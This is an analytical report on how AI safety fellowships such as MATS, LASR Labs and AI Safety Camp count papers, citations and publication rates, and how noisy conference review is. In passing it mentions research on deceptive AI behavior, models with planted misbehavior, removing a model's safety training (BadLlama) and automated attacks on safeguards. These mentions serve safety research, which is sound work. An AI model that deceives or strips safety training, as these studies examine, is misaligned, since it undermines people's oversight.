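# Measuring the research output of AI safety fellowships: venues, citations and counterfactual credit

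## AI safety fellowships and the kinds of research they produce

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-term research program, usually about three months long, in which people early in their research careers work on a project supervised by a more experienced researcher, called a mentor. AI safety is the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical research, such as working out what goes on inside a model, and research on law and policy. Most programs call their participants fellows, though a few call them scholars. Mentors usually have jobs elsewhere, at an AI company, a government institute or a university. The fellowship program recruits and supports the fellows, while the host organization employs the mentor or houses the project.

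Programs report their success partly in papers, conference acceptances and citations. Papers are easy to count, but a count doesn't show what the fellows produced, what they would have produced anyway, or whose work it was.

A citation is one document's reference to another, and people often treat a paper's citation count as a rough sign of its influence. A fellowship's counterfactual output is what its fellows produce minus what they would have produced without it. If a fellow writes three papers in a year and would otherwise have written two, the counterfactual output is one paper. This difference matters because many fellows had other research to do. When MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley and London, asked one winter's participants how they might otherwise have spent the time, 24% mentioned independent safety research without a mentor. Credit is the share of a joint paper assigned to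 each person or organization behind it.

### Three program designs

MATS stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security; acknowledgments in older papers use its former name, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The program is organized into streams, each a research agenda led by one or more mentors. Applicants apply to streams, and mentors rank the applicants they want. Between late 2021 and January 2026, MATS supported over 500 researchers and more than 100 mentors. The main program is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for 12 weeks, plus housing, travel and weekday meals. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS also offers each fellow $24,000 of compute (processor time for running and training models).

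Most fellows have their own project, but many share one. At the end of the winter 2026 program, MATS (2026) listed 54 posters from 87 fellows, all of whom had contributed to the poster session. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, had the most posters (17), followed by oversight and control (13) and governance and strategy (8).

Most MATS fellows spend longer in the extension phase than in the main program, so calling MATS a three-month program understates the effort behind its papers. Roughly three quarters of fellows continue their research, with more autonomy, in an extension of 6 to 12 months. The autumn 2026 terms from MATS were a stipend of $7,680 a month and $8,000 a month in compute. MATS estimates that about 60% of all fellow time falls in the extension, which is roughly consistent with these durations. If 75% of fellows stay for 26 weeks, the average fellow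 spends 19.5 weeks in the extension and 12 in the main program, so the extension takes up 62% of the total. With 12-month extensions, the share would be about 76%.

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) runs a 13-week, full-time, in-person program in which each team writes an academic-style paper. In the first week, participants study a handful of candidate projects and state their preferences. The program then sorts them into teams of three or four, each with a supervisor from an organization such as Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute. The teams spend the remaining 12 weeks writing and submitting their papers. Each participant receives £15,000 for living expenses, plus food, office space and flights. One paper from the program is *A is for Absorption* (2024), a study of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into separate, more readable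 features.

AI Safety Camp is part-time, online and mostly unpaid. For the edition that ran from January to April 2026, the camp invited people with some research experience to propose projects. Organizers helped refine the proposals, and each accepted project lead then picked a team from the applicants. People a year into a PhD qualified as leads, as did graduates of MATS or an earlier camp. Leads had to work at least 10 hours a week, while the teams met weekly and set their own hours. The camp had no money for stipends when it recruited those leads. When it has funds, it pays $1,500 to a project lead and $1,000 to a team member. Its budget for the next edition allows up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute.

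The amount of work behind a paper therefore varies widely between programs. A LASR team spends 36 to 48 person-weeks on one after the opening week. A MATS fellow working alone spends 12 weeks, or 38 with a six-month extension, about as much as a whole LASR team. An AI Safety Camp lead who works the minimum hours over the 14 project weeks contributes 140 hours, or three and a half full-time weeks. A comparison of papers per fellow across programs would mostly reflect these differences in design.

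### From a mentor's idea to a posted paper

In a typical MATS project, the mentor supplies an idea, or a short list of ideas, and supervises the fellow, who does most of the work. MATS pays for the stipend and compute and provides a research manager, while the mentor's regular employer still pays the mentor's salary.

In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run together, mentors pitch projects at an opening session, and fellows can pitch their own, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out and look for early signs of failure before they submit their preferences. From the second week, each project has a primary mentor, normally the person who pitched it, who makes the main decisions at its milestones.

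Other streams divide the choice of topic differently. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. One of the biosecurity mentors gives fellows wide freedom to define their own projects, subject to agreement. At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, mentor and fellow choose a project together, based partly on the center's research goals. It is therefore hard to say in general whether a MATS paper carries out the mentor's idea or the fellow's.

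Once the topic is fixed, a fellow works 40 hours a week and can expect at least one hour a week with the mentor. Over 12 weeks, that is 480 hours of work and a guaranteed 12 hours with the mentor. The 12 hours understate supervision because they leave out messages and comments on drafts, and because some mentors give more time (two or three hours a week is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center). Hours also differ in value, since one remark from a good mentor can save a month of work. The research manager typically meets the fellow weekly as well, to track progress and help when the work stalls.

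AI models now do some of the work in fellowship research. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether measurements of electrical power can limit hidden computing, and two of its authors thank MATS for making their work on it possible. The authors used language models, mainly Claude Opus 5, to write, refactor and debug their code. They derived the mathematics themselves and had models check the algebra.

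MATS has traditionally asked participants for a research plan midway through the main program and a presentation at the closing symposium, but not a paper. Admission to the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of those two milestones, and much of the writing comes afterwards. In 2024 the extension ran from April 1 to July 25. MATS noted that this period included the May 22 deadline for NeurIPS and the May 29 deadline for an interpretability workshop at ICML, both leading machine learning conferences. Projects often finish late in other programs too. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a former fellow of Pivotal, another such program, recalls that most people completed their projects after the program ended.

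The last step is to post the manuscript publicly, with a list of authors and usually a note of thanks to the program. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025), a MATS paper on which sentences in a model's written reasoning matter most, also includes a statement of who did what. The two first authors, Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar, contributed to the research, engineering and writing. Neel Nanda was the main supervisor. Arthur Conmy proposed the resampling method for measuring a sentence's importance and gave feedback. Stefan Heimersheim appears only in the acknowledgements, for his ideas about experiments. Such statements are useful, but they don't show how much each contribution mattered. For example, a reader can't tell from this one how much the resampling method contributed to the paper, or who first thought of the question.

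Fellows sometimes help with their mentor's own research. In the 10th AI Safety Camp, in early 2025, the researcher Abram Demski gave weekly lectures on his research agenda and met each of his four students individually. The students helped him revise his paper on the agenda, and two of them became co-authors. Anyone crediting the camp with that paper has to decide what the two students added to work Demski had already begun.

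### The forms of output

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. A main-track paper has passed competitive peer review and appears in the conference's proceedings. A workshop paper is presented at a themed event attached to the conference, usually a day long, with lighter review and generally no formal proceedings. In a notice about its NeurIPS papers, the University of Central Florida describes the workshops there as a less formal setting for exchanging ideas (UCF, 2025). "Published at NeurIPS" can truthfully describe either kind of paper, so the phrase is ambiguous unless the track is specified.

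A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. LASR Labs accepts any of these three forms as the result of a team's work.

A forum post is an article published without needing peer review on a community website such as LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers respond in the comments. Researchers use posts for early results, negative results and arguments that don't suit a conference paper. A policy report addresses officials or the public and may never be submitted to a machine learning venue. In the winter 2026 MATS cohort, some fellows audited leading AI companies against the European Union's code of practice, and others mapped gaps in the US Congress's authority over AI-enabled biological attacks. Software covers code, datasets and test environments that other researchers can run. One MATS team that winter built a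 tool that plants thousands of tempting security traps in real codebases to see what triggers deceptive behavior in AI models.

These forms overlap, and one project often yields several. A team at the 10th AI Safety Camp spent about six weeks testing whether linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect deception. The team submitted that work to a workshop in mid-February, ran further experiments for two months, and then started on a new test setting, for which it won a grant of computing time. The same edition of the camp also produced a course on legal liability for AI, a set of recorded lectures, a framework for automating attacks on models' safeguards, and a campaign of short videos and street flyers in San Francisco. A count of papers would exclude the flyers. That may be right for a measure of research, but it leaves out part of what the organizers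 set out to do, because the program hosts advocacy on purpose.

### Who uses the figures

MATS lists its total publications and citations on its application page, and LASR Labs tells applicants about three papers in the main conference at NeurIPS 2025 and a best-paper award at an ICML workshop. The useful figure for someone choosing between programs is the chance of leaving with a paper, which a total doesn't show.

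Applicants care about publications because they expect employers to. LASR Labs presents a fellowship paper as both a published result and evidence that its author can do research. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* lists its author's lack of a PhD and of first-author papers at highly rated conferences among the gaps that made a mentor's endorsement so valuable. An employer is judging one person and needs to know what that person contributed to the paper, and the program's total output is little evidence of that.

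Mentors give up some of their own research time, and when a project comes from their agenda, a finished paper advances that agenda. Fellows in the Anthropic stream often receive funding and mentorship after MATS to complete their work, which usually results in a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

Funders use a fellowship's research output to judge its track record, but more output isn't always the goal of their grants. Open Philanthropy describes the purpose of its £230,010 grant, *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*, as helping people move into full-time AI safety careers. AI Safety Camp raises part of its budget from small donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. Its appeal for the 11th edition listed seven papers alongside 43 jobs and $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at the camp. One donor, Austin Chen, gave a small sum on the principle of rewarding good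 past work, but said he had no inside view of how good the camp had been and was mostly deferring to what he had read online.

Programs also commission studies of themselves. The organizers of AI Safety Camp paid for an assessment by Arb Research, a consultancy whose co-founder Gavin Leech is an alumnus of the camp. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, thought the camp's largest contribution was new researchers rather than papers, but they still used publication records to identify those researchers. They didn't grade the research because they found its value too hard to assess, and they called the number of publications a simpler measure, "though flawed".

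## How a program arrives at its publication count

To count its publications, a program must decide whose papers qualify, which kinds of work to include, how to treat work finished after the program, and which dates to cover. Anyone who turns the total into a rate must also decide how many fellows to divide it by. Programs rarely publish these decisions. MATS publishes more data than most programs, so the effect of these decisions is easiest to see in its figures.

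### MATS's running total

MATS publishes a running count of publications in its recruitment material. The table lists four of these counts, along with citation counts and the organizational h-index. An organization's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its listed papers have at least h citations each.

| Where MATS published the figures | Works | Citations | h-index | People | Period |
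|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for winter 2026, due October 2, 2025 | 115+ "arXiv papers" | 5,200+ | 32 | 450+ researchers | 3.5 years |
| Call for summer 2026, due January 18, 2026 | 150+ "papers" | 7,400+ | 37 | 446 fellows | 4 years |
| Call for autumn 2026, due June 7, 2026 | 200+ "publications" | 12,300+ | not given | 527 alumni | not given |
| Application page, November 2026 | 215+ "research publications" | 17,000+ | 59 | not given | 4 years |

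MATS changed the unit it counted from one announcement to the next. In its call for winter 2026, it counted arXiv papers, which anyone can look up on one server. In the next call it wrote just "papers", and by June it was counting "publications", which can include policy reports, essays and forum posts. The total rose from 150 to 200 in about five months. MATS didn't say how much of that rise, if any, came from a broader definition.

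Between June and November, the total on MATS's application page rose by only about 15, which is hard to reconcile with the program's research page, where the 20 newest entries are all dated September 14 or later. MATS may update the total only occasionally, or the research page may include works that the total leaves out. The total may also cover only the stated period of "four years". In January 2026, that period went back almost to the program's start in late 2021. By November it went back only to late 2022, so a literal four-year total would have lost some early papers while gaining new ones.

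Citations grew 3.3-fold over the series while works grew 1.9-fold, partly because old papers keep collecting citations.

The number of people also depends on when they are counted. MATS reported 446 fellows in January and 527 alumni in June, a difference of 81, which is close to the size of the winter 2026 cohort (87). Dividing January's 150 papers by 446 fellows gives 0.34 papers each. Dividing June's 200 publications by 527 alumni gives 0.38, but most of the newest fellows had published nothing yet. Dividing the 200 by the earlier 446 gives 0.45, which is somewhat too high because a few of the newest fellows had published. The choice of denominator therefore changes June's rate by 0.07, more than the 0.04 difference between the January and June rates.

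### Whose papers, and which works

MATS's research page lists each work's authors and, separately, the fellows among them. A work appears to qualify if at least one author was a fellow. This is full counting, in which the program gets credit for one whole paper however many other people wrote it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, for example, has 19 authors, and MATS marks one of them, Meg Tong, as a fellow. The WMDP benchmark, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge listed on MATS's *Summer 2023* cohort page, has 57 authors and one marked fellow. Fractional counting would give the program credit for 1/57 of that paper.

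MATS doesn't mark its alumni consistently. On its *Winter 2024* page, MATS marks Alex Cloud as a fellow on a paper about gradient routing, a training method that confines what a model learns to a chosen part of the network. On its research page, MATS marks Cloud on a December 2026 paper about hidden tendencies in language models, but not on an October 2026 follow-up about gradient routing, where Cloud is the last author. MATS marks Aidan Ewart as a fellow on two winter 2024 papers, but not in the author list of AuditBench, a 2026 set of models with planted misbehavior for testing auditing methods. On the summer 2023 page, MATS marks Shashwat Goel on *Representation Engineering* but not on the WMDP benchmark.

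MATS may mark people only when they did the work as part of a fellowship. That would account for Ewart, and perhaps for Goel. It fits Cloud less well, because both of Cloud's 2026 papers appeared in the same autumn, more than two years after the winter 2024 cohort.

These inconsistencies don't change a full count, because each of the papers has another marked fellow. They do change a fractional count and the number of fellows who have published. Counting Cloud as a fellow raises the fellows' share of the follow-up paper from three of its seven authors to four. For one entry, the marking could determine whether the work counts at all. *When the farm doesn't need its cattle*, an essay about distributing wealth after AI has replaced human labor, has one author, Sanjana Iyer, and the space for fellows in its entry is blank. It would therefore be included in a count of entries but not in a count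 of works with a named fellow.

The same person may also appear under different names. The research page lists Chen Yueh-Han as an author and John Chen as the fellow on the same paper, and the summer 2023 page has both Ann-Kathrin and Annah Dombrowski. A person can usually work out such cases, but a script that looks for exact matches will miss them.

For its summer 2022 cohort, MATS lists *SolidGoldMagikarp*, a forum post about strange words that make GPT models misbehave, beside a conventional paper on how small networks learn mathematical operations. Counting posts is defensible because some are influential, and it makes a large difference to publication counts in this field. In a 2024 survey of its alumni, MATS found that 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, and that the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post (45%).

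A publication count also depends on what is treated as a single work. Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham have two papers on the research page, dated two weeks apart, about using measurements of electrical power to monitor AI computing. The papers address different questions, so publishing both is legitimate, but another team might have combined them. Two cohorts can also claim the same work. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* is on the summer 2023 list, but MATS also credits its summer 2024 cohort with contributions to a debate paper that won a best-paper award at ICML 2024, apparently the same paper. If so, adding up the cohorts' lists would count it twice.

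### Three rates from one cohort

Even with a fixed list of works, "papers per fellow" can mean several things. The winter 2024 cohort had 63 fellows, and its page lists 19 works.

Dividing works by fellows gives 19/63, or 0.30 works per fellow. Many of the works have several fellows as authors, so if all 63 fellows listed their own papers, the lists would have 38 entries in total, an average of 38/63, or 0.60. Those entries would come from 32 fellows, because Thomas Kwa has three works and four other fellows have two each. This means 32/63, or 51%, of fellows have at least one work.

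Applicants can use the 51% to estimate their chance of leaving with a paper, and funders can use the 19 as the number of papers the cohort produced. The 0.60 describes a typical fellow's publication record, but multiplying it by the number of fellows would give twice the cohort's actual output.

### Work finished after the program

The strictest rule would count only papers posted before the program's last day. For MATS, that would exclude most of the output, since fellows do much of their writing in the extension phase. The loosest rule would count everything a former fellow ever publishes. MATS said in January 2026 that fellows "have co-authored" over 150 papers, which is compatible with either rule.

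The loosest rule counts every paper by an alumnus, so a program's total grows even if the program closes. MATS describes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, as both an alumnus and a mentor. Under this rule, much of Apollo's research would count toward MATS's total. MATS doesn't seem to go that far when it marks authors as fellows. Hobbhahn co-wrote the *Situational Awareness Dataset*, a test of what language models know about themselves, but the summer 2023 page marks only two of the other authors as fellows, Rudolf Laine and Alexander Meinke.

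A sensible compromise is to count any work that began during the fellowship, no matter when it was published. This matches what people usually mean by a program's output. But someone has to judge when the work began, which can be hard when a fellow's later job grows out of the same research.

A program also has to know when each work appeared, and MATS's public dates are not reliable for this. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* is dated September 15, 2023 on the research page and August 9, 2026 on the summer 2023 page. The later date is probably when the entry was updated. In late November 2026, two entries on the research page already had dates in December. Sorting the entries by these dates would put some papers in the wrong year.

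### Publication rates by cohort

The most detailed public figures come from 31 analyses of MATS admissions, generated on May 10, 2026. They are unsigned and on a separate website from the program's own, but MATS staff or someone working for MATS almost certainly produced them, because they draw on anonymized applications, mentors' evaluations and alumni records that an outsider wouldn't have. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* also discusses the planning of the autumn 2026 cohort from the inside and cites a memo on how to filter graduating fellows. In the overview, MATS (2026) notes that one data problem was "saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI assistant did some of the analysis.

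MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker of alumni publications. It numbers main programs 5.0, 6.0 and so on, and their extensions 5.1, 6.1 and so on, and lists each person only under the latest stage they reached. The table gives the share of people with at least one tracked publication, and the last column combines the two groups.

| Cohort | Main program only | Extension | Both |
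|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2024) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 (winter 2025) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | none yet | 12 of 87 (14%) |

The 14% for cohort 9 is low mostly because its fellows had had little time to turn their research into papers when the count was made. The analysis includes this caveat, with estimates of about six months to publish for cohort 9 and about two years for cohort 6. Cohort 9 also had no extension group yet, so its first column includes everyone, while the same column for earlier cohorts includes only the people who didn't continue. Both differences make it a mistake to compare 12 of 87 with 10 of 21.

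In an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS found that 33% of 18 respondents from the cohort 8 extension had a publication. By May 2026, the tracker listed publications for 63% of 75 people from that extension. The share for the cohort 7 extension rose only slightly, from 75% of 20 respondents to 80% of 46 people. Most fellows who publish may therefore do so within about a year of the main program, but the evidence is weak because the groups are small and alumni chose whether to answer the survey. Successful alumni were probably more likely to respond, which would have inflated the earlier figures.

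Extension groups look productive partly because fellows get six months or more to finish their papers. Admission is also selective. In spring 2024, MATS admitted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied to the extension, and applicants needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding. Fellows who meet those conditions are more likely to publish even without the extension. The tracker also moves everyone who extends out of the main-program row, leaving only people who didn't apply, didn't get in or had other plans.

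Admission decisions alone could produce a larger gap in publication rates than cohort 8's. Suppose that 60 of 100 fellows would publish with or without an extension, and that the program admits 75 fellows to the extension, including 50 of those 60. Then 50 of the 75 extension fellows publish (67%), compared with 10 of the other 25 (40%), even though the extension made no difference in this example. The real extensions surely helped some fellows finish, but the table can't show how many.

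Combining the two groups, as in the last column, removes the effect of sorting fellows within a cohort, but not differences between cohorts in who was admitted. Models fitted to application data predicted moderately well which fellows would publish (an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These scores overstate the models' accuracy, since the models were tested on the same small samples they were fitted to. For cohorts 8 and 9, the most useful predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's earlier publications, so a cohort's publication rate partly depends on how many of its members had published before they arrived.

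The tracker also has gaps. Cohort 5 had 63 fellows, but its two groups contain only 51 people. Some of the missing 12 may have joined a later cohort, in which case the tracker counts them there. The cohort's publication rate would be 52% if none of the 12 had published and 71% if all of them had. The tracker is closer to complete for cohort 8. According to MATS's call for winter 2026, 75 of that cohort's 98 fellows were continuing, and the tracker has those 75 plus 21 others, for a total of 96.

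The analysis also has a small internal discrepancy, since a second table lists 13 published fellows in cohort 9, not 12. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, an early version of the prediction model dropped most people from cohorts 6 to 8 because it excluded anyone with missing application data. The analysis now fills those gaps with averages, which affects the predictions but not the publication rates. The analysis also never defines a publication, which is a bigger limitation for the rates. The outcome is labeled "post-program publications" but includes anyone with at least one tracked publication, so the figures may include papers that alumni wrote in later jobs.

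The tracker also shows how one program can count the same person twice. It has 584 entries, while the table above has 382 people. The likely explanation is that a fellow who went from 8.0 to 8.1 has an entry for each. In total, 215 of the 382 people had a publication, or 56%. Dividing those 215 people by the 584 entries would give 37%. (The match with November's 215+ publications is almost certainly a coincidence, since one figure counts people and the other counts works.)

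### The same fellow in two programs

Fellows often go through more than one program. Among 647 current and former fellows of nine programs, including MATS, ERA and Pivotal, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of the 218 MATS fellows, 45 had done another fellowship, 33 of them before MATS and 15 afterward, so three had done both. Thirteen people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time mentorship program, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and six between MATS and ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England.

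The program rosters in that dataset add up to 665, 18 more than the number of people in it (647), presumably because some people are on two rosters. Adding up different programs' publication totals counts some papers twice in the same way. The combined total would be 21.5% too high if every program counted everything its alumni publish, each paper had one fellow as an author, and the 139 people with a second fellowship had done exactly two and published as much as everyone else.

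Co-authorship makes the problem worse, because fellows from different programs can write a paper together even if none of them attended both. Gabriel Mukobi, who wrote the WMDP benchmark with 56 co-authors, is listed as a former fellow in ERA's *Alumni outcomes*. So is Pranav Gade, whom MATS marks as a fellow on *BadLlama*, a 2023 paper about cheaply removing the safety training from one of Meta's models. Under a rule that counts all work by alumni, MATS and ERA would each count both papers. ERA doesn't publish a total, so nobody has counted these papers twice, but an estimate of the whole field's output could easily do so.

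Counting only projects that began in the program would remove many of these duplicates, but not all, since a fellow can start a project in one program and finish it in another. The overlap may also grow as programs recruit together. MATS shares some applicants with a program it calls AFP (probably the Anthropic Fellows Program), according to its *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*. The only reliable way to get a total for several programs is to merge their lists of works and remove the duplicates, which requires the programs to publish those lists.

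### What other programs disclose

Most programs disclose less about their publications than MATS does. SPAR told people registering for its December 2025 demo day that earlier projects "have been accepted at ICML and NeurIPS". It gave no number and didn't say whether these were main-track or workshop papers. If the statement is true, at least two projects were accepted, but a reader can't infer much more.

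*Research program for AI risks* makes a stronger claim, that most of SPAR's projects result in papers. The demo day featured more than 90 projects from about three months of work. If most of those resulted in papers, there would be at least 46, compared with the 35 or so that MATS added to its total between its autumn and January calls. SPAR may well be that productive, since it runs many small projects at once. But "papers" could include unpublished write-ups, and readers can't tell without a list.

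Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time. In its call for summer 2026, it describes the usual output as a paper or policy brief along with blog posts, but gives no total. It does report that it accepted about 90% of those who applied for an extension in its previous cohort. This matters when comparing its publication rate with another program's, because extensions give fellows more time to finish.

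ERA reports more than 200 fellows, and it publishes 12 testimonials and the current workplaces of 27 selected alumni. One 2025 fellow says that ERA had a large counterfactual effect on the research project *Deep Ignorance* and on how the team promoted it. The fellow credits advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows. A publication count would treat this paper the same as one that ERA had barely influenced. But ERA chose which testimonials to display, so this one can't show how common such help was.

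None of these programs has claimed a precise total, so none has misreported one. Their statements just can't support a comparison with MATS's 215.

### What a report has to state

For someone outside the program to reproduce a count, a report has to state at least the following:

- How many fellows the count covers, from which cohorts, with each person counted once even if they extended or came back.
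- What makes a work count as the program's. "At least one author was a fellow" is enough if the report also says whether papers by mentors and staff qualify.
- Which kinds of work are in the total, with separate subtotals for peer-reviewed papers, preprints and everything else. A preprint that later appears at a conference should count once.
- How the program treats work published after the fellowship, for example by requiring that the project began before the main program ended.
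- The first and last publication dates that the count covers, and the day on which someone made the count.
- The list of works itself, with a permanent link for each and the fellows' names as they appear on the paper.

Comparing publication rates also requires giving every cohort the same amount of time to publish. A program could report the share of fellows who published a qualifying work within 18 months of the end of the main program, ignoring later publications and leaving out cohorts that haven't reached 18 months. In May 2026 that rule would have excluded cohorts 7, 8 and 9 from MATS's table. The remaining rates would have covered older cohorts but been comparable.

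MATS already has most of this information. Its tracker records an identifier for each person and a count of their papers, and its website lists authors, fellows and links for many of the works. MATS would mainly need to choose one definition of a publication, correct the dates and publish the full list beside the total.

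## What acceptance at a conference, a workshop or a preprint server shows

A program's publication list can include both a paper that four reviewers read closely and one that nobody checked beyond its subject category. Readers can tell from the venue's name which kind of check a paper passed, as long as the list gives the name in full.

### Who checks the work, and for what

For most fellowship papers, the strictest check is peer review for the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three of the largest machine learning conferences. Reviewers who don't know the authors' names score each paper, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision. ICLR 2026 had about four reviews per submission.

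*Submission policies for ICLR 2027* describes review as separate judgments of correctness and significance. Correctness depends on whether convincing evidence supports the paper's main claims. Significance depends on whether the finding is new, unexpected and important, which the conference calls "entirely subjective". Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so even their judgment of correctness rests mostly on what the authors report. Their judgment of significance reflects the tastes of machine learning researchers, who may not care whether a result makes AI safer.

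Main-track review takes months. NeurIPS set a May 6 deadline for its 2026 conference and scheduled decisions for September 24, 20 weeks later. ICLR's 2026 cycle took 17 weeks, from September 24 to January 22. Both waits are longer than the main program of a typical fellowship, so a decision on work done in the program almost always comes after it ends.

Workshops are quicker and more varied. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals and typically lets each one advertise its own call for papers. That 22% acceptance rate is for workshop proposals, not papers. Organizers recruit their own reviewers, who usually write shorter reviews and give more weight to whether a paper fits the theme. For 2026 the suggested submission date was August 29, and organizers usually decide within about a month. Most workshops have no formal proceedings, so authors can generally submit the same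 paper to a main track later.

On arXiv, volunteer moderators check that a manuscript is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they don't assess whether the results are right. A newcomer may also need an endorsement from an established author. Most papers appear within a few days. A preprint therefore establishes little more than that the work exists and when the authors posted it.

LessWrong's moderators look over new users' first posts, while established users can publish immediately. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for research on making AI systems do what people intend, restricts posting to members and features selected posts from LessWrong. On both sites, substantive scrutiny comes after publication, in the comments, and ranges from none to a detailed rebuttal. LessWrong also holds an annual review in which users reassess posts from the previous year.

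There is no common standard for reviewing policy reports, so the process depends on the publisher. Colleagues usually comment on drafts, and some organizations also ask outside experts. There is usually no record of what a publisher turned down, so readers have to rely on its reputation instead of an acceptance rate.

### Acceptance rates at the three conferences

The table's figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), ICLR's 2026 retrospective, the ICLR and ICML fact sheets (2026), and Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*.

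| Main track | Submitted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 31.9% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

Differences of a few points between conferences' acceptance rates may not mean much, because the conferences count submissions differently. ICLR's 27.4% rate counts every valid submission, including 5,042 that authors withdrew, often after seeing poor reviews. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, the rate was 39%. ICML's 2025 total leaves out papers that the chairs rejected without review, according to an official email quoted in the discussion thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*

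The average acceptance rate is also too low a benchmark for most fellowship papers. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the conference's list of reviewers. The chairs rejected a quarter of these without review, and the rest were accepted at about half the rate of other papers. If the overall acceptance rate was 27.4%, the rates were roughly 31% for papers with a reviewer among the authors and 12% for papers without one. A fellow's paper belongs in the first group if the fellow's mentor is a co-author and reviews for the conference. A program that gets 27% of such papers accepted is doing slightly worse than the average for that group.

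Workshops rarely publish their acceptance rates. Many plausibly accept more than half of the papers submitted, but a reader who sees "accepted at a NeurIPS workshop" usually can't find out how many papers that workshop rejected.

### When two committees judge the same paper

In 2014 the program chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how much a decision depends on who makes it. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

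The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 on a larger scale. Alina Beygelzimer and three colleagues describe the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The committees reviewed 882 papers this time and disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun its review.

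Both figures are clearly better than chance would produce, but still a long way from agreement. Half of each committee's acceptances were disputed, and each committee had accepted about half of the 203 disputed papers, so each accepted roughly 203 papers in total, or 23% of all submissions in the comparison. If each had picked 23% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35% of all papers (2 × 0.23 × 0.77), and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed more on rejections, with each turning down about 85% of the papers the other turned down.

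NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published another two-committee experiment since, and submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The 2025 chairs wrote that this growth makes reviewing noisier, because it brings in less experienced reviewers and area chairs, and because new topics have few qualified reviewers. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end an argument with the authors. On balance, the chairs thought their decisions met the standards of earlier years. They may be right, but only another two-committee experiment could show whether committees still agree as often as they did.

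A rejection may also have nothing to do with the paper. In 2025 NeurIPS reversed decisions in 11 cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their authors had broken its rules on using AI when reviewing other papers.

### What five papers a year can show

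This much noise makes a single year's result close to uninformative for a program that submits five papers a year. If each decision is as likely to be reversed as those in the 2021 experiment, a second committee would have a 73% chance of reversing at least one of the five (1 − 0.77⁵). Some reversals would cancel out, but the number of accepted papers would still differ about 60% of the time.

The number of accepted papers also varies because a year's papers may happen to be good or bad. If each of a year's five papers has a 25% chance of acceptance, the program will get none accepted in 24% of years and three or more in 10%. A funder who compares those years would see a large fall or rise even though the program had not changed.

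Even large differences in acceptance rates between programs are hard to detect. Suppose two programs each submit five papers a year, and each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance in one program and a 50% chance in the other. The weaker program will have at least as many papers accepted as the stronger one in 30% of years. Pooling four years of the weaker program's results gives 20 papers, but the standard error on its acceptance rate is still about 10 percentage points, and few fellowships have kept the same design for that long.

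### Trying again

Authors can resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere, and publication lists rarely include the earlier attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one acceptance in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three attempts give a 94% chance at workshops with a 60% acceptance rate, and 58% at main conference tracks with a 25% rate.

Using real main-track acceptance rates changes the result little. A paper submitted to NeurIPS 2025, then ICLR 2026, then ICML 2026 would have a 60% chance of being accepted at one of them, calculated as 1 − (0.755 × 0.726 × 0.734). The three rounds take about a year.

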